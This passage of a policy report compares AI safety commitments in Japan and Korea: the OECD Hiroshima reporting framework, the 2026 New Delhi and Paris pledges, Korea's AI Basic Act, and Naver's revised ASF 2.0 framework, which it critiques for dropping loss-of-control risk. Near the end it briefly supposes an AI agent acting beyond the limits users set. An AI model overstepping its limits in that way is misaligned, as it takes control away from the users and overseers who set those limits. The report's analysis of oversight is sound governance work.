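OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that the questions follow the eleven actions in the Hiroshima code of conduct. They cover risk management, information security, incidents, governance, safety research, and ways to show where content came from. This is broader than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments but requires less of a company, which only has to describe its current practices. A developer could apparently report that it has no threshold for severe risks and still participate properly.

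The OECD does not check the answers. It warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks, and that its recognition of a participant does not certify compliance with the Hiroshima code. According to Hersey's *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'* (2025), the OECD analysed the first round of reports and found that they varied widely, partly because the reporting tool had so little structure. The new version is more structured, with different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy other companies' systems, and it also covers AI agents.

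The reports still have some advantages over a document like Samsung's. They are dated and kept in one place, and the OECD invites companies to update them every year, so an outsider can compare what NEC wrote in 2025 and 2026. The University of Tokyo (2026) summarized a discussion in which one speaker said the system was based on the idea that voluntary reports build trust and trust brings business value. The speaker also said that making the framework a global standard was a shared strategy, and not only for the G7.

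None of the twelve frontier safety policies METR counts comes from a Japanese company. A Hiroshima report could include thresholds and conditions for stopping, but a company can file one without adopting them. On this evidence, Japan's large developers have reported publicly more regularly than Naver or Samsung, but have not made the promises the two Korean firms made in Seoul.

### Company pledges in 2026

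The next set of company promises came in February 2026 at India's AI Impact Summit, where the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that they are voluntary and have two parts. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, the companies agreed to improve understanding of how people use AI, partly to inform policy on jobs, and to support evaluations in many languages and contexts. These commitments are very different from promises about severe risks.

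DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI as signatories. Outlook Business adds a few more Indian companies. Neither mentions a Japanese or Korean company, but both give examples rather than full lists, so this is weak evidence that none signed. Evaluation in many languages would have suited Naver, which has worked on Korean benchmarks. Japan's communications ministry promoted the Hiroshima process at the summit, co-hosting an event about it on 17 February, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026).

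A Japanese developer, Sakana AI of Tokyo, did sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November 2026. Ten companies joined, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists all ten, and none is Korean. Unlike Japan's larger developers, Sakana AI does not appear in the OECD's list of Hiroshima reports.

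The Paris Call is more relevant to severe risks than the New Delhi text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Its signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promise shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. Signing therefore did not commit Sakana AI to any particular threshold.

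Six countries signed the Paris Call, but Japan and South Korea did not. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took part in the meeting and asked for closer international cooperation on AI safety, but did not sign. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı, so Naver and Samsung could still join.

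## 2026: Naver's revised framework and the Korean AI law

Naver's revised framework, ASF 2.0, is dated 7 July 2026. The company presented it the next day at an AI safety forum in Seoul. It shifts the focus from models, the subject of the 2024 framework, to the services that Naver builds from them.

Naver (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, it has put AI into services people already use, a strategy it calls "On-Service AI". Its examples are AI Briefing, AI Shopping Agent and AI Tab, a conversational search service launched in June 2026, and it plans more agents for particular fields. Second, a service no longer depends on a single large language model, as it usually did in 2024. Naver now combines large and small models, some from other companies, and a combination can have faults that none of its parts has alone. Third, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

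### What the AI Basic Act requires

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of rules: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider duties for high-impact AI in sensitive fields. The safety rules are the part of the Act most similar to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

These safety rules, in Article 32, apply to AI that the enforcement decree calls "high-performance". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold at a total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, used in training. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists a second condition, that operating the system may pose systemic risk. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a draft notice published with the decree covers finding, assessing and reducing risks throughout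 a system's life, managing incidents and submitting the results.

The threshold is high, at ten times the European Union's equivalent of 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold.

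There is no evidence that any Naver or Samsung model reaches 10²⁶. In January 2026, the government believed that no existing model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The Asia Business Daily reported much the same about the draft decree in September 2025, but added that the government expected such models soon. Developers elsewhere may have passed the threshold since. Naver doesn't give its models' training compute in either version of its framework, nor does Samsung in its training-data summary.

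The rules for high-impact AI are more likely to affect both companies. They cover systems in ten sectors, including health care and loan screening, that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. According to Cooley, an operator must:

- give a meaningful explanation of the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data
- make and carry out a plan to protect users
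- provide for human intervention and supervision
- document what it has done to make the system safe and trustworthy

The operator also has a softer duty to "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before putting the AI into a product. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact. Such a system would have to meet both sets of rules.

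Enforcement is light. The Act has no criminal penalties, and the science ministry favours what the US International Trade Administration calls a "minimum regulation" approach.

Naver built the Act's high-impact category into ASF 2.0, as the matrix below shows, but left out the high-performance category. Nothing in ASF 2.0 depends on how capable a model is or how much compute went into it.

### Sorting the risks

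Naver starts with nine categories of risk. It lists three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three things to protect for each of them (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). It doesn't define the ecosystem, which presumably includes the merchants and others who depend on a service, and it gives no examples for the nine cells. For the shopping agent, they might look like this:

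| | Life and physical safety | Economic value | Unjust discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | The agent recommends a heater with a known fire risk | It picks a needlessly expensive heater | It shows older users worse offers |
| **Members of society** | The heater starts a fire that injures a neighbour | The agent helps someone buy stolen goods | It repeats a slur in a product description |
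| **AI service ecosystem** | A courier has an accident rushing to meet a delivery time the agent promised | The agent leaves honest small sellers out of its results | It ranks sellers lower because of where they come from |

This checklist is more useful for an ordinary product than the 2024 framework. It prompts a team to consider people who never use the service, and sellers as well as buyers. The toxin example from the 2024 matrix would also fit, since a chatbot that helped someone make a poison would threaten the lives of members of society. But Naver doesn't mention weapons in ASF 2.0, so a team would have to think of that risk itself.

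Staff then use the "AI Impact Assessment Matrix" to decide what precautions a service needs. They first ask whether it belongs to a "special domain", meaning an area where high-impact AI under the Act is used. If it doesn't, they consider how broad its use is, because a service's impact can grow as its use expands.

| Type of service | Naver's rating | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assess the impact before launch and continue safety evaluations afterwards |
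| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Set up safety measures suited to the service in advance |
| General domain, broad use or high impact | Notable risk | Set up safety measures suited to the service in advance |
| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low risk | Set up basic safety measures, then respond to problems and make improvements after launch |

Shopping is not one of the Act's ten sectors, so the agent would be in the general domain. The agent covers a wide range of products and buyers, which makes its use broad and its risk "notable". Naver would need safety measures ready before launch, such as a filter that removes recalled heaters from the results.

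If Naver then let the agent decide which shoppers could pay in instalments, the service would come close to loan screening and probably fall into the special domain. If staff judged the impact to be high, Naver would have to assess the service before launch and keep evaluating it afterwards. The main advantage of the new method is that it distinguishes between the two uses. A review of the model alone would miss the difference, because the underlying model might be the same in both cases.

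Unlike the 2024 matrix, this one has no cell that rules out deployment. Even the highest rating leads only to an assessment and more evaluations. Naver says that it uses safety evaluations to determine whether a service meets its standards, which implies that a service could fail. But it doesn't set out the standards in ASF 2.0 or say what happens after a failure. It doesn't define "high" and "low" impact either, so two teams could disagree about the same service, as they could in 2024.

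### Who carries out the reviews

Naver applies all this to each service through a process called CHEC 2.0, which adds safety to the 2022 ethics consultation and runs from planning to evaluation after launch. Service teams work through it with guidance from Naver's AI Safety Center, and new risks they find are added to the list of categories.

Naver used CHEC 2.0 on AI Tab at every stage from design to launch, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026). The company plans to use it on other AI services, including those it has already launched. Lee's report of the launch does not mention any faults the review found in AI Tab or any changes Naver made as a result.

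There are three layers of oversight:

1. The teams that run services and develop models apply the framework.
2. The AI Safety Center and a risk management working group support and supervise them. Both belong to the organisation of the chief responsibility officer (CRO).
3. The board of directors, which Lee Hae-jin chairs, or its risk management committee makes the final decisions.

Naver set up the AI Safety Center in March 2026. Neither ASF 2.0 nor press reports of the launch name the centre's head. Naver appointed Yoo Bong-seok, the executive above the centre, as CRO from 1 February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"*. Digital Today describes Yoo's job as overseeing policy and risk management across the company. Song Dae-seop, who presented ASF 2.0 in Seoul, is AI Safety Policy Leader, but that title does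 not establish that Song runs the centre.

The AI Safety Center has one clear advantage over the Future AI Center, which had the main safety role in 2024, because it works only on safety. The Future AI Center was also responsible for advancing Naver's AI technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. Naver says the new centre is independent of the teams it supports, but it is part of another executive's organisation, whereas the Future AI Center reported directly to the chief executive. Naver still has no published rule about which problems must reach the board.

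### The Progress Report

In ASF 2.0, Naver promised to publish regular accounts of its safety work. *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026) reports that Naver issued its first AI Safety Progress Report about ten weeks later, on 16 September 2026, with cases of ASF 2.0 applied to real services. Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reports that Naver divided the risks into 110 items and ran 10,000 checks. Naver manages risks separately for each service because the same model can pose different risks in search, shopping and weather.

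A list of 110 items is far more specific than nine categories. But the number of checks measures effort, and it shows little about the services' safety without the failure rate and the difficulty of the tests. If Naver had spread its 10,000 checks evenly, each item would have had about 91. Passing all 91 checks for one risk would only rule out a failure rate above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is enough to catch common faults such as rude or inaccurate answers. For a severe risk, where one failure in a million conversations could matter, random checks on this scale would be far too few, and testers would need to search deliberately for ways to make the system fail.

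Still, the Progress Report is a real improvement on the 2024 framework and a step towards the public reporting that Naver promised in Seoul.

### What happened to loss of control

The biggest change is that Naver no longer mentions loss of control. It says it built the new categories on the misuse risks in the 2024 framework.

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Models | Services |
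| Loss-of-control risk | One of two main risks | Not mentioned |
| When to evaluate | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Strongest action | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and continue evaluations |
| Publishing evaluation work | No promise | Regular progress reports |

Naver does not say in ASF 2.0 that it still evaluates its frontier models every three months, and the evidence about the old framework's status is mixed. Naver's AI safety page presents only ASF 2.0 and offers only that version for download. The name "ASF Beta" also suggests a trial version that the new one replaces. *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that Naver has split its single performance-based standard, which included the sixfold trigger, into context, use and impact.

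The reissued PDF of the 2024 framework lists the AI Safety Center as its manager, but the center did not exist before March 2026. Naver must therefore have edited the PDF that month or later, yet it kept the three-month cycle, the sixfold trigger and the "do not deploy" cell, and did not mark the document as withdrawn or out of date. If Naver had abandoned these rules, it would have had little reason to list a new manager for them, unless it only wanted to tidy its archive.

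ASF 2.0 has probably replaced the old rules, since Naver presents it as the current version of the same framework. Until Naver clarifies this, nobody outside the company can confidently hold it to the three-month cycle.

If the old rules no longer apply, there is a gap between Naver's framework and the law. The model in the earlier example was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the sixfold rule, Naver would have evaluated a successor for loss of control at 3.6 × 10²⁵. Without that rule, Naver could multiply the training compute by sixteen and stay below the decree's threshold, and ASF 2.0 would not require a test for loss of control at any point.

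Naver also dropped its category for extreme loss of control at an awkward time, as AI agents became part of its business. It had the category in 2024, before it had a shopping agent. At the end of ASF 2.0, Naver notes that agents now reason and act by themselves within limits that users set, and it promises to look at risks that need new definitions. An agent that goes beyond those limits would be a small-scale case of losing control.

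### Should a company manage services or models?

Naver has a good argument for looking at services, because most of the harm that a search and shopping company is likely to cause will come from how it uses AI, and it cannot control the training of the models it takes from other companies. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, similarly describes training compute as an unreliable predictor of risk and recommends removing the threshold from Article 32 of the Act. Under this proposal, South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body that tests models, would instead evaluate deployed systems in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings.

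Naver's Seoul commitments instead concern severe risks from frontier models, and some of these, such as the theft of a model's weights, arise before there is a service to review. Naver also wants to help other countries build sovereign AI. If a foreign government ran a model based on Naver's technology, the service would belong to that government, so it is unclear whether CHEC 2.0 would cover it.

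It is similarly hard to see how ASF 2.0, which was written for search and shopping, would apply to defence work. On 7 July 2026, the date on the framework's cover, ZDNet Korea ran a story about Naver and the aircraft maker KAI building AI "brains" for fighter jets and drones. 박's article lists that story among its related reports.

Naver could combine the two approaches. The commitments allow a company to base its thresholds partly on where it will use a model, so a framework built around services could meet them. Naver could add thresholds and a stopping rule for its own models in a few pages and leave the rest of ASF 2.0 unchanged. ITIF's objection to relying on compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can test directly for dangerous capabilities.

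### Self-assessment and outside checks

NewsWay, a Korean business site, reported on 5 October 2026 that AI safety was moving from "self-checks" to outside verification. It said OpenAI and Google DeepMind were bringing in external evaluations, and that Naver and its rival Kakao combined their own assessments with outside ones.

ASF 2.0 supports a weaker version of that claim for Naver. The company says it seeks advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions, and that it works with the AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body. An adviser sees what the company chooses to show and may have no right to publish an objection. ASF 2.0 does not commit Naver to letting an outside body test a service before launch or to acting on the experts' advice. Naver offers more than it did in 2024, but it still judges its own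 services.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the AI company World Labs, thinks developers should not be the only ones to evaluate the safety of advanced AI, ZDNet Korea reported in September 2026. Li called for common standards and for oversight that includes independent bodies, universities and governments.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a public body, could do some of this. It has tested major Korean and foreign models since it opened in November 2024, but it kept the results private. In June 2026, it decided to release them gradually and in more detail, according to ZDNet Korea. If those results include Naver's models, readers will be able to compare the company's account of its safety with the institute's findings for the first time.

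The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that AI can harm even people who do not use it, and that the public needs somewhere to take new concerns about it. Naver includes members of society among the groups it protects, but the feedback and complaint channels it describes in ASF 2.0 are for people using its services. The neighbour injured by the heater would therefore have no obvious way to report the injury.
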